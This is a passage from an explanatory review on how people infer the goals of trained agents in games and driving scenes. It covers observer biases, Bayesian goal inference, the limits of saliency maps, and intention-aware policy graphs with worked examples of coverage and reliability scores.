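The 1,500 recorded games contain at most 600,000 timesteps, so most of these combinations never occur in the data. Adding one yes-or-no feature, such as whether an onion is on the counter, would double the number of combinations and could leave fewer observations for each state that does occur, which would make the probabilities in the graph less reliable. How precisely people can state a goal therefore depends partly on how much recorded behaviour is available.

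### Agreement between observers

If observers propose different goals, an explanation that satisfies one may fail for another. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) measured how much observers agreed in Block Words, a game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. One hundred people took part, 50 for each of 16 scenarios. The video paused several times so that they could type any number of guesses and remove earlier ones. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possibilities.

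The researchers gave each of a person's n guesses a probability of 1/n, so somebody almost certain of "take" who adds "make" to be safe gets the same probabilities as somebody torn between the two. They compared two sets of probabilities using *intersection over union*, which is the sum of the smaller probability for each word divided by the sum of the larger ones. Identical answers score 1. If one observer guesses only "take" and another guesses "take" and "make", the smaller probabilities add up to 0.5 and the larger ones to 1.5, so the score is one third.

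Zhi-Xuan and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared the halves' average answers, which gave a score of 0.44. By the calculation above, that corresponds to two groups sharing about 61% of their probability. Their best computer model scored 0.35 against the human answers. Two individuals would probably agree less than two groups, because averaging evens out personal differences. The researchers had also excluded more than a fifth of the responses, which came from people who never updated their guesses or never removed any.

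Everyone in Block Words knew the goal was a word, so nobody had to consider whether the agent was tidying up or doing nothing in particular. Observers of an unfamiliar agent might agree less about its goal. They might agree more in a kitchen, where one purpose seems obvious, even if the agent had a different one.

The model that matched people best kept only two candidate words at a time. It generated words that completed the visible letters, then dropped those that made the agent's moves look irrational. When the blocks spell "ink", for example, "pink" is a candidate, but it becomes unlikely once the agent puts the T on top of the P. If people guess in a similar way, a free answer contains only the few goals that the scene brings to mind.

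Other agreement figures in these studies don't measure agreement between participants. Alshehri and colleagues' figure of about 75% is how often four of them agreed when sorting the explanations into categories. da Silva Ferreira and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the missions with the program's.

Alshehri and colleagues also studied domain experts, using commentary on professional matches of StarCraft, a strategy game. In a sample of 300 passages, they found 132 in which commentators predicted what a player was trying to do. The commentators were watching human players. They also worked in pairs, so when two of them agreed, they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

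Language models can propose goals too. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model generates its own hypotheses from a description of the situation and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The method then updates the hypotheses' probabilities after every observed action. Suppose "prefers Chinese food" and "prefers Mexican food" are equally likely at first, and the model estimates that a diner would enter the Chinese restaurant with probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. If the diner goes in, the probability of a preference for Chinese food rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

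The observer's knowledge of the situation also matters. In two of the paper's test cases, the diner takes the same path to the Chinese restaurant, but in one the Japanese restaurant is closed. An observer who knew only the path could not tell whether the Chinese restaurant was the diner's favourite or second choice.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a ready-made list of goals for stacking blocks. In one case the model narrowed 21 goals to eight. In another, after a single move, it kept every goal on the list because the move could have led to many of them. Keeping several goals is reasonable, but it doesn't give researchers a single goal to judge an explanation against. If a language model names the same goal as a human observer, that only weakly confirms the goal, because the model learnt from human writing and may share the observer's assumptions,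 for example about what cooks usually want.

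## How do people misread an agent's goals?

People infer an agent's goals using habits they formed by watching other people, and they apply those habits to almost anything that moves. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and asked them to describe the shapes' behaviour. The viewers gave the shapes intentions, emotions and personalities. The film is hard to describe without doing so. In one scene, for example, the circle opens a door to get into a room. But the shapes had no goals, so the ease with which people see a goal is poor evidence that an agent has one.

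The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. To predict whether a cook in Overcooked will fetch a dish, an observer could trace the signals inside the computer (the physical stance) or rely on what the designers built the cook to do (the design stance). An observer taking the intentional stance instead assumes that the cook wants to serve soup and knows where the dishes are, and predicts that it will go to them. Outsiders can do this because it requires no knowledge of the network. But the prediction is only as good as the assumption that the agent's actions make sense given what it wants and knows.

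The psychologist Bertram Malle gives a more detailed account of everyday explanation, which Montese and colleagues apply to self-driving cars. In this account, people first decide whether somebody acted intentionally. They judge an action intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would bring it about, formed an intention to act, had the necessary skill and was aware of acting. People explain unintentional behaviour only by its causes, such as a wet floor. For intentional behaviour, they usually give the person's reasons, meaning desires and beliefs, but they may also mention what lay behind those reasons, such as personality or culture, or what allowed the action to succeed.

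The first decision, whether the behavior is intentional, matters a great deal for the cook that stood beside the serving tile holding soup and kept turning to the counter. An observer who considers the turning intentional will look for a reason and probably find one. If the network's output served no goal in that state, that reason is wrong.

People's judgements of intention also depend on more than the actor's goal. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who starts a programme to make money and doesn't care at all how it affects the environment. His goal was profit in both versions of the story, but 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally when the programme harmed it, and only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the programme helped. One proposed explanation is that people learn more about someone's mind when that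 person breaks a norm than when they follow one. If people judge machines in the same way, they will more readily see a purpose in a self-driving car's harmful side effects than in its helpful ones.

### Planning run backwards

An agent that plans starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer can run this backwards, as in the earlier example of the diner, by asking how likely each possible goal makes the agent's actions. Cognitive scientists have modelled human goal inference in this way since the 2000s, usually with Bayes' rule:

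P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′).

Here P(g) is the probability the observer assigns to goal g before seeing action a, and P(a | g) is the probability of that action if the agent had that goal. The sum runs over all the goals the observer considers.

Suppose an observer twice sees the stuck cook interact with the counter instead of serving the soup. The numbers below are invented for illustration, except for the 1/6 probability that a cook choosing at random among six actions picks any given one.

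| What the cook might be doing | Probability at first | Probability of the action if so | After one such action | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to serve soup | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Trying to keep the counter clear | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Acting at random | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

For soup, the product is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The products for the other two goals are 0.048 and 0.003, and all three add up to 0.096, so the probability of soup is now 0.045 / 0.096 ≈ 0.47. Two odd actions have lowered it from 0.90, and soup is no longer the most likely goal.

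The two actions are enough only because the observer had already thought of the counter as a possible goal. Bayes' rule redistributes belief among the goals on the list but cannot add one. Without the counter's row, the probability of soup would still be 0.80 after both actions, and the observer would probably dismiss them as slips.

### Assuming that the agent is competent

The 0.05 in the table applies to a cook that nearly always acts sensibly when trying to serve soup. Suppose instead that the cook is so badly trained that it would fumble with the counter 30% of the time while trying to serve soup. With 0.30 in place of 0.05, the probability that its goal is soup after two such actions is 0.73 instead of 0.07. An observer who overrates the cook's skill will therefore mistake a failed attempt at one goal for a successful attempt at another.

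The same assumption can also lead observers to credit an agent with a sensible goal that it doesn't pursue. In the video game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, so anybody who knows this would expect a trained agent to surface when its oxygen runs low. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a study of claims about game-playing agents, lists a counterexample from Rupprecht and colleagues (2018). Their agent died mostly of suffocation rather than in collisions with enemies, and they concluded that it had not learnt how important surfacing was. Participants in the Ms. Pacman goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues likewise tended to prefer goals that would be sensible for a player.

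People may also overrate what an agent understands. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video of somebody trying to trick a robot called Pepper. While the robot looked away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen per cent of participants attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots like Pepper have no working model of other minds and so cannot hold such a belief. The participants who made this mistake were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

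Observers cannot infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without assuming that it has at least some skill, because an agent that is bad enough at everything could be trying to do anything.

### Projecting one's own goals and beliefs

People who know little about someone's preferences or beliefs tend to assume that these resemble their own. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tested whether people make the same assumption about an AI system. Participants looked at 89 images and guessed which of two labels an image-recognition network had given each one. One label was correct, and the other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network was right, the label it was most likely to confuse with the correct one. A group of 41 people saw only the images, and another 46 also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced the network.

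Without heat maps, participants expected the network to be right in 73% of trials, though it was right on only 30 of the 89 images. The gap exaggerates their error, because the researchers deliberately included many images that the network got wrong. The result also doesn't show whether participants assumed that the network sees what they see or that it is usually right. People find such images easy, so both assumptions lead to the same answers.

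The heat maps provide better evidence of projection. Yang and colleagues proposed that people compare a heat map with the one they would draw themselves to justify each label, and favour the label whose imagined map is more similar. To measure these imagined maps, the researchers asked other participants to outline the important regions for each label. Their model is again Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) P(c | x),

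where c is a label, x the image and e the heat map. The last term is how often people chose the label without a heat map. The term before it falls exponentially as the heat map becomes less similar to the drawings, at a rate that is the model's only adjustable number.

The model's predictions of how accurately people would guess on each image had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their actual accuracy. Part of this fit probably comes from the last term, since the people without heat maps had judged the same images. But the full model also predicted the answers better than that term alone when the researchers left out each image in turn and predicted the answers for it from the rest. So people seem to read a heat map by comparing it with their own reasons.

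This habit makes explanations less dependable. Heat maps raised participants' accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about three when the network was right. On 33 of the 89 images, people guessed worse with the heat map than without it. Yang and colleagues studied labels rather than goals, so their model may not apply unchanged to agents. With the stuck cook, an observer with the same habit would ask what they themselves would be doing if they turned to that counter with soup in their hands. Their answer would describe a person, who would know that full hands can't pick up an onion.

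Observers can assume that an agent sees what they see, as well as that it wants what they want. One clip in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* shows a car that slows down before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Viewers watch from above, so they may notice the pedestrians before the car can detect them. They may then think that the car is slowing down for the pedestrians rather than for the blind corner.

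### Generalising from a few episodes

If an agent does something odd in one game out of twenty, somebody who watches ten games has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it. An explanation based on those games may fit all of them and still be wrong about the agent. Watching more games helps only if they include situations in which the agent would behave differently.

Research on game-playing agents in the late 2010s is a well-documented case. Researchers often explained these agents with saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the game screen to highlight the parts that most affect the network's output. They watched the agent play, looked at what was highlighted and inferred what the agent was doing. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims of this kind in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in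 40 they also explained its behaviour. One claim was that an agent in Space Invaders had learnt "a sophisticated aiming strategy". Researchers ran a further experiment for only three of the claims.

Two of those experiments changed the game. In Ms. Pacman, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that their agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right next to it. The agent went past without eating it. Anybody who had watched its ordinary games would have said it was collecting pellets. In Space Invaders, the agent cleared a triangle of enemy ships by shooting from the left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them.

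Atrey and colleagues also tested three claims of their own, based on striking or well-known behaviour they noted while watching several games. They trained one agent for each of two Atari games, using versions in which researchers can change the position of any object.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall and reach the top bricks through it, and a popular explanation is that they have learnt to aim at tunnels. The saliency map seemed to support this, since it highlighted the tunnel. If the explanation is right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, and the highlight grew stronger when the tunnel moved right and weaker when it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well did not restore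 the pattern. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels. However, the test did not measure where the ball went, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency map often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to navigate the board. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned different rewards under each change, usually because it died early, and the two changes that scrambled the order of the numbers harmed its play, but the highlighting hardly changed. So the agent depended on the display, which few people would guess from its movements, but the saliency map did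 not show which changes would matter.

The third claim, that the agent watched for nearby enemies in order to avoid them, was based on enemies seeming to light up as they approached. If the claim were true, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its highlighting would be clearly negative. Over 1,000 frames of one game, it ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer and farther away, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04, so the pattern they had noticed while watching was barely present.

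Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. They tested only two games and one training method, and they did not measure how many games people watch before settling on an explanation. Later research supports their caution without repeating their tests. Heat maps misled participants on 33 images in 2022, and Yang and colleagues also cite findings that different explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners read too much into them. Even so, a 2024 review of self-driving research found repeated use of SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, despite its known mathematical problems and the difficulty people have using it.

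### Keeping a story because it satisfies

Observers have little reason to look for another explanation once they have a satisfying one, and they find explanations that mention a purpose especially satisfying. The best evidence comes from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, which reports two linked experiments with 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long.

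In the first experiment, 54 people each watched seven scenes. The researchers told them where the blue car was going and asked for four answers per scene: a description of what the car did, why it acted this way to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Half read that the car was self-driving, and half read only that it was a car. Even when asked for a plain description, participants used phrases that express a purpose, such as "waited to" or "in order to", in 138 of 361 answers.

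In the second experiment, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations, but not the plain descriptions. They judged how much each explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, and whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a quality score. Explanations that seemed to be more about the car's goals had higher quality scores, and people felt they helped more in judging when to trust the car. The goal rating predicted both quality and helpfulness better than mentions of other road users, the road layout or traffic laws did. Quality scores did not detectably depend on whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or simply a car.

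Asking writers for the car's purpose had little effect on how well their answers scored. Answers about how the situation influenced the car scored about as well as answers about why it acted, and both scored only slightly better than answers about what would change its behaviour. Writers often mixed these types, and raters liked signs of a goal in any of them. For the car that stopped at the crossing, an explanation that it acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

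These ratings don't measure whether an explanation is true, because the researchers animated the scenes themselves and there was no trained driving policy for an explanation to be right or wrong about. The ratings also don't show whether satisfying explanations help people predict what a vehicle will do. In earlier experiments with a simple program that judged whether somebody was over the drink-driving limit, people found explanations such as "if the person had drunk less" more satisfying than explanations of what caused the result. People's preferences therefore depend on the system, and they may value explanations that give a purpose most when the system looks like an agent.

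*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found a related preference. Participants imagined a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket without asking, and ranked five explanations of why it did so. The odds that people would prefer an explanation were about eleven times as high when it included what the assistant treated as important, in this case a short journey. Including a belief roughly doubled the odds, and including a desire raised them by 72%. The assistant was again fictional, so the survey could not measure whether the most popular explanation was also the most accurate.

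These experiments show that people like purposes, but not that they hold on to a false one. The rover study comes closer to showing this, because its participants were reluctant to abandon a program's flawed prediction. Some explanations also survive because no evidence could count against them. Atrey and colleagues quote the claim that an agent in Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. If the agent spares the next diver, somebody can say that it understood this time. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects matter, what the agent has learnt about them and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

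A company could exploit people's preference for explanations that cite a purpose. After a crash, it could say that its car "wanted to avoid the pedestrian", which presents the car as a well-meaning driver and draws attention away from the people who designed it.

### The case for human guesses

People do revise their guess about an agent's goal when its behaviour no longer fits. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) studied this in a maze where an agent tries to reach one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens only one door. Eight people watched ten episodes, six of which contained detours or failures, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. In one episode, the agent picks up a key and seems to be heading for the yellow gem, then turns back to fetch a second key, which it needs to reach the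 blue gem. People's guesses moved from yellow to blue once it turned back.

The researchers compared these guesses with two computer models. The first assumes that the agent knows the best route to every gem but sometimes makes a random slip. It still gave yellow a high probability after the agent had turned back, because it treated the return as a slip. The second assumes that the agent plans only a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again, so the agent can set out without a key it will need. Its probabilities correlated with people's average guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the first model. People therefore seem to allow for poor planning when they infer an agent's goal.

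The pilot was small, and its participants had some advantages. They knew that the agent wanted one of three gems, so the true goal was always among their options. The agent was also short-sighted in a way familiar to people, whereas a network may fail in ways that no person would. The correlation measures how closely the model matched people's judgments, not how often people were right. But in maze episodes played by people, the same model had identified the correct goal 79% of the time by three quarters of the way through, which suggests that this kind of reasoning works well on human players.

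Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend relying on such guesses partly by arguing that people attribute intentions constantly, so the burden of justifying the practice "can be ignored". This argument only weakly supports attributing goals to machines, because people have practised mostly on other people, who share their needs and can correct wrong guesses. Several goals can also fit the same behaviour, so even an observer who knew about the biases and avoided them could not always tell which goal an agent has.

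Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue more convincingly that people can test a guess after making it. Once an observer has written a hypothesised goal as states and actions, the agent's recorded behaviour can be evidence against it, however natural the goal seemed. If none of the proposed goals explains part of the agent's behaviour, they advise re-examining that part and proposing new goals.

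## How can a guessed goal be tested against the agent's behaviour?

An observer can test a guessed goal by deriving a prediction from it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this with an intention-aware policy graph, which gives the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the goal from each simplified state. If that probability is high during much of the recorded behaviour, the goal accounts for much of what the agent does. If it is nearly always low, either the guess is wrong or the agent rarely has an opportunity to fulfil the goal.

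### From recordings to a graph

The researchers record the agent's behaviour and use a discretiser to turn each timestep into a simplified state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) advise keeping the full recordings, because a later question may need a different discretiser. A program then counts how often each state, action and transition occurred. The counts give P(s), the share of timesteps the agent spent in state s, along with estimates of the policy P(a | s) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | a, s).

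None of this requires access to the agent's network, and anyone can check a probability against the timesteps it was calculated from. The probability of a longer sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, assuming the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current simplified state and not on how the agent got there.

To illustrate the method, suppose there are three states and we have 100 recordings of a cook. Each recording starts in state A and lasts four timesteps, so there are 400 visits to states in total.

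| State | Situation | Visits | P(s) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holding soup, one step from the serving tile | 100 | 0.25 | Leads to B with probability 0.8, otherwise to X |
| B | Holding soup, facing the serving tile | 80 | 0.20 | The cook delivers the soup with probability 0.9 |
| X | Everything else | 220 | 0.55 | Never leads to a delivery |

### Passing a goal backwards

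The observer now adds the goal of serving soup as ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d contains only state B and a_d is "interact". According to the graph, the cook is in a position to deliver 20% of the time and delivers in 90% of those cases. But these figures cover only B, and an onlooker would already expect a delivery when the cook is in A. Most states in a real task are like A or even further from delivery.

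Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore define an *intention value* for every state, which is the probability that the agent will fulfil the goal if it starts from there:

I_d(s) = Σ P(seq) × P(a_d | last state of seq).

The sum runs over all sequences of states and actions that start in s and end in a state in S_d, without fulfilling the goal on the way. There may be infinitely many of them, because an agent can go round in circles, so the program works backwards from the goal:

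1. It sets the value of every state to 0.
2. It adds P(a_d | s) to each state in S_d. In the example, B gets 0.9.
3. For every state that can lead there, it multiplies the amount it has just added by the probability of that step, and adds the result. A gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
4. It repeats step 3 from the states it has just updated, and stops when the amount to pass on falls below a small limit, usually 0.0001.

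X keeps a value of 0. If the program passes through a state in S_d on the way back, it skips the cases in which the agent performed a_d there. If it didn't skip them, a cook who always delivers two soups would get a value of 2, which is an expected number of deliveries rather than a probability.

The formula has no deadline, so it can give a high value even when the agent is unlikely to reach the goal during a game. Suppose a cook waits in a state where it has a 0.1% chance of moving to B at each timestep. It will get there eventually, so the formula gives the waiting state a value of 0.9, which the limit in step 4 lowers only to about 0.8. But in a whole game of 400 timesteps, the cook would reach B only about a third of the time. The value can also be high because the goal is easy to reach rather than because the agent seeks it, a problem Montese is working on.

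### Threshold, coverage and reliability

An intention value of 0.1 means that the agent will probably not fulfil the goal, but a person who expects to see the goal may still take it as confirmation. The explainee therefore chooses a *commitment threshold* C, which is the lowest value at which they are willing to say that the agent intends the goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe it as a measure of the explainee's scepticism. If S(I_d) is the set of states in which I_d(s) ≥ C, the two measures of the goal are:

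coverage = Σ P(s),

reliability = Σ P(s) × I_d(s) / coverage,

with both sums over the states in S(I_d). Coverage is the share of time in which the explainee attributes the intention to the agent. Reliability is the average probability that the agent will fulfil it.

At a threshold of 0.5, the explainee attributes the intention to serve soup in A and B. Coverage is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, and reliability is

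(0.25 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.9) / 0.45 = 0.80.

At a threshold of 0.8, only B qualifies, so coverage falls to 0.20 and reliability rises to 0.90. Raising the threshold always lowers coverage and raises reliability, because it removes the states with the lowest values. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot coverage against reliability for all thresholds, so that explainees can choose a balance, and use the area under the curve as an overall score. They report most results at a threshold of 0.5.

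Reliability is an average of values that all reach the threshold, so it can never be lower than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a reliability of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because any goal that receives a score gets at least 0.5. A wrong guess shows up mainly as low coverage. In the 2024 experiments, the goals had high reliability for the cook that acted at random in the Simple kitchen, but they applied to it less than 0.1% of the time.

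Low coverage doesn't refute a goal either, because the agent may seldom have a chance to pursue it. The self-driving car that Montese and colleagues studied showed an intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk only 1% of the time, which is unsurprising if it seldom met pedestrians. The 2024 paper concludes that the listed goals do not capture an agent's behaviour if no threshold makes both measures reasonably high. A goal the agent really has can fail this test if the agent seldom has a chance to pursue it.

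Reliability is also predicted from the graph, so it can differ from what the agent did afterwards if the simplified states leave out something important. In the example, the predicted and observed rates are both 0.80. The cook went on to deliver after 72 of the 100 visits to A and 72 of the 80 visits to B, or 144 of 180 visits.

Suppose a cook enters a corridor from the left 60 times and always goes on to deliver soup, and enters it from the right 40 times and never does. If the graph has only one state for the corridor, that state gets a value of 0.6, and so do the states on either side that lead into it. At a threshold of 0.5, the claim "it intends to serve soup" is then wrong every time the cook comes from the right. The reported reliability of 0.6 doesn't reveal this error, because it matches the overall frequency of deliveries.

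### Asking what, why and how

Researchers can use the same graph to answer questions about a particular moment. A program answers "What do you intend to do in state s?" by listing every goal whose intention value reaches the threshold. In state A, it returns "serve soup (0.72)" at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing at 0.8.

"Why do you take action a in state s?" asks whether the action makes a goal more likely. For each goal that the explainee attributes to the agent in s, the program computes the expected change in the intention value:

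Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s),

summed over the possible next states s′. Suppose that moving right in A always leads to B and every other action leads to X. Moving right then raises the value by 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, so the answer is "in order to serve soup". Any other action lowers it by 0.72, so serving soup cannot explain it. An action that lowers the value on average may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket to get rich. The program therefore also reports how likely the action is to raise the value, and by how much when it does. If no goal passes either test, the researchers call the action unintentional as far as the graph and the listed goals are concerned.

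The formula needs an exception for the action that fulfils the goal. Delivering the soup in B takes the cook to X, where the value is 0. Without the exception, the formula gives −0.9, which implies that the delivery does not help to fulfil the goal.

More importantly, the formula compares an action with the agent's average behaviour. Before the agent can fulfil a goal, the value of a state is the average of the values that follow it, so gains and losses cancel out. In A, a gain of 0.18 occurs 80% of the time and a loss of 0.72 occurs 20% of the time, so each amounts to 0.144 on average. If one action lowers the value, another must raise it, even when the agent chooses without regard to the goal. A sensible-sounding answer to a "why" question is therefore not evidence that the agent has the goal.

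Some of the answers are also very weak. When Montese and colleagues asked why their car braked as another vehicle cut in, the answer was that braking served the goal of changing lanes to the left, with a 20% chance of raising its value by 0.008. They call this increase negligible and suspect the car had a goal missing from their list, such as avoiding an obstacle.

The question "How do you plan to fulfil the goal from state s?" has two kinds of answer, and the simpler one is a single path. At each step, the program looks at every state that has ever followed the current one, picks the one with the highest intention value, and lists the action and what changes. The path is optimistic because the program would pick even a one-in-a-thousand outcome if it had the highest intention value.

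For the other kind of answer, the program simulates attempts, drawing each step at random according to the graph's probabilities. An attempt fails if the intention value drops below the threshold, and succeeds once the agent reaches a state in which it could fulfil the goal. With a threshold of 0.5, attempts from A succeed 80% of the time. This is higher than A's intention value of 0.72 because the simulation doesn't check whether the cook then delivers the soup.

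In an example from the 2025 paper, the cook trained with a human-like partner stands in the Simple kitchen, holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Its value for serving soup is 0.505, so it just counts as intending to serve soup at a threshold of 0.5. Interacting with the pot furthers this goal because it raises the value by 0.08. The plan is to interact, move right, move down and interact again. The values after the first three steps are 0.82, 0.89 and 1.

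The increase of 0.08 brings the average value after interacting to about 0.585, so the 0.82 in the plan reflects an unusually good outcome. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute the low starting value to the partner, who is near the dishes and often takes one too, in which case the cook often leaves the serving to the partner.

The graph contains nothing about actions the agent never took. In this state, the cook had only interacted, moved down or moved up, so the graph can't show what would have happened if it had moved left.

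### Goals that almost any behaviour fulfils

A goal can score perfectly on both coverage and reliability while telling the explainee nothing. For example, every agent fulfils the goal "take any action in any state" at every timestep, so the goal's intention value is 1 everywhere and it scores 1 on both measures at every threshold.

The 2025 paper's definition excludes this exact goal, because it allows only one action per goal. But it does allow "move up, wherever you are", which is almost as trivial. The formula has no deadline, so the value of this goal is the probability that the agent will *ever* move up. A cook that picks one of six actions at random has an 84% chance of moving up within ten timesteps, and that chance approaches 1 as the cook continues. The random cook would therefore score about 1 on both measures for a goal it does not have.

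Less extreme goals have a milder form of the same problem. Adding states or actions to a goal's definition cannot lower its intention values, because anything that fulfils the narrower goal also fulfils the broader one, so coverage rises or stays the same. Reliability may dip when new states only just reach the threshold, but the broadest goal scores 1 on both. An observer who adjusts a definition to improve its scores will tend to make it vaguer.

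Montese and colleagues allow a goal to include several actions, and some of their goals are very broad. For example, "Ignore pedestrians" at medium or high speed includes every action that does not involve braking. They also list two opposite goals for stop signs. The car approaches a stop sign properly if it brakes or stops near the sign, and ignores it if it does anything else there. Both goals were reliable, at 83.6% and 90.2%.

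These seemingly contradictory figures are compatible because the measure only requires the car to fulfil a goal at some point. Suppose a car spends two seconds near a stop sign, which is four frames of the driving data, and brakes in each frame with probability one half. It has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94 of braking in at least one frame, and the same probability of failing to brake in at least one frame. A car that brakes at random can therefore appear committed both to obeying stop signs and to ignoring them. A better definition would cover the whole approach to the sign, for example by requiring the car to stop before passing it.

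MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure on which empty goals score nothing. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume that it pursues a given goal than if we assume that it acts at random. Because an agent may be clumsy, they consider every level of skill. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, and they keep the policy that predicts the agent best. The score is

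E[Σ (log π(a | s) − log 1/n)],

where π is that best-predicting policy, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best policy for predicting its moves also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, that policy's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

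By the same calculation, if the cook in state B delivers 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other five actions, it scores about 1.31 for the goal of delivering soup, out of a maximum of log 6 ≈ 1.79. For the goal "take any action", the same cook scores 0, because every policy fulfils that goal equally well and the most random of them picks actions purely by chance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always 0 for a random policy and for a goal that the agent cannot influence.

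The measure has its own drawbacks. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, although the paper suggests making such scores negative. The measure also requires a model of how actions affect the goal, and its single score for a whole policy doesn't explain any particular action. It could still be used to check a goal before anyone uses that goal to explain behaviour.

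### Adding goals to the list

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested only a few goals in Overcooked but mention others, such as picking up an onion when the pot isn't full. They say that adding more goals would make more behaviour interpretable "without affecting reliability". The claim about reliability is true of each goal already on the list, because the program computes every goal's values separately. In the example, serving soup keeps its reliability of 0.80 whatever other goals the observer adds.

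It isn't true of the combined figures, which the paper also reports. To combine goals, the researchers give each state the highest of its intention values:

I_Any(s) = max I_d(s), over all listed goals d.

Suppose the observer adds a goal with a value of 0.55 throughout X, and no higher than that of serving soup in A and B. At a threshold of 0.5, the explainee now attributes some intention to the cook in every state, so coverage rises from 0.45 to 1. Combined reliability becomes

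0.25 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.66.

Before the addition, the explainee had a correct account of the cook's purpose 36% of the time, a wrong one 9% of the time, and none the other 55% of the time. Afterwards, the account was correct 66% of the time and wrong 34% of the time. Someone who is just curious may prefer the longer list, but an accident investigator may prefer the shorter one, because a wrong purpose could misdirect the investigation.

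Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the new goal's contribution and restores the original figures. A goal with a value of 0.95 throughout X would instead raise reliability to about 0.88. An added goal raises or lowers reliability depending on whether it is more or less reliable than the old list in the states it newly covers. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that a low threshold and enough goals could produce an answer for every state, "at the cost of being wrong several times".

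Taking the highest value also affects how finely an observer should divide goals. In kitchens with several pots, the 2025 paper defines a separate goal of starting to cook for each pot. A cook with an onion might put it in the left pot with probability 0.45 and in the right pot with probability 0.45. Neither goal reaches a threshold of 0.5, so the cook appears to have no intention, but a single goal of filling either pot would have a value of 0.9. The broader goal describes this cook better, but the scores would favour it even if the explainee needed to know which pot.

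### Making the test harder to pass

The most basic safeguard is to write down the goals, the discretiser and the threshold before looking at the behaviour that will test them. Otherwise, an observer can try twenty goals, keep the three that score well, and report their scores as if those three had been the only candidates. In the cooking experiments, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues wrote the goals after watching the agents. They advise proposing new goals for unexplained behaviour, which is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but higher coverage of the same games does not confirm the new goals.

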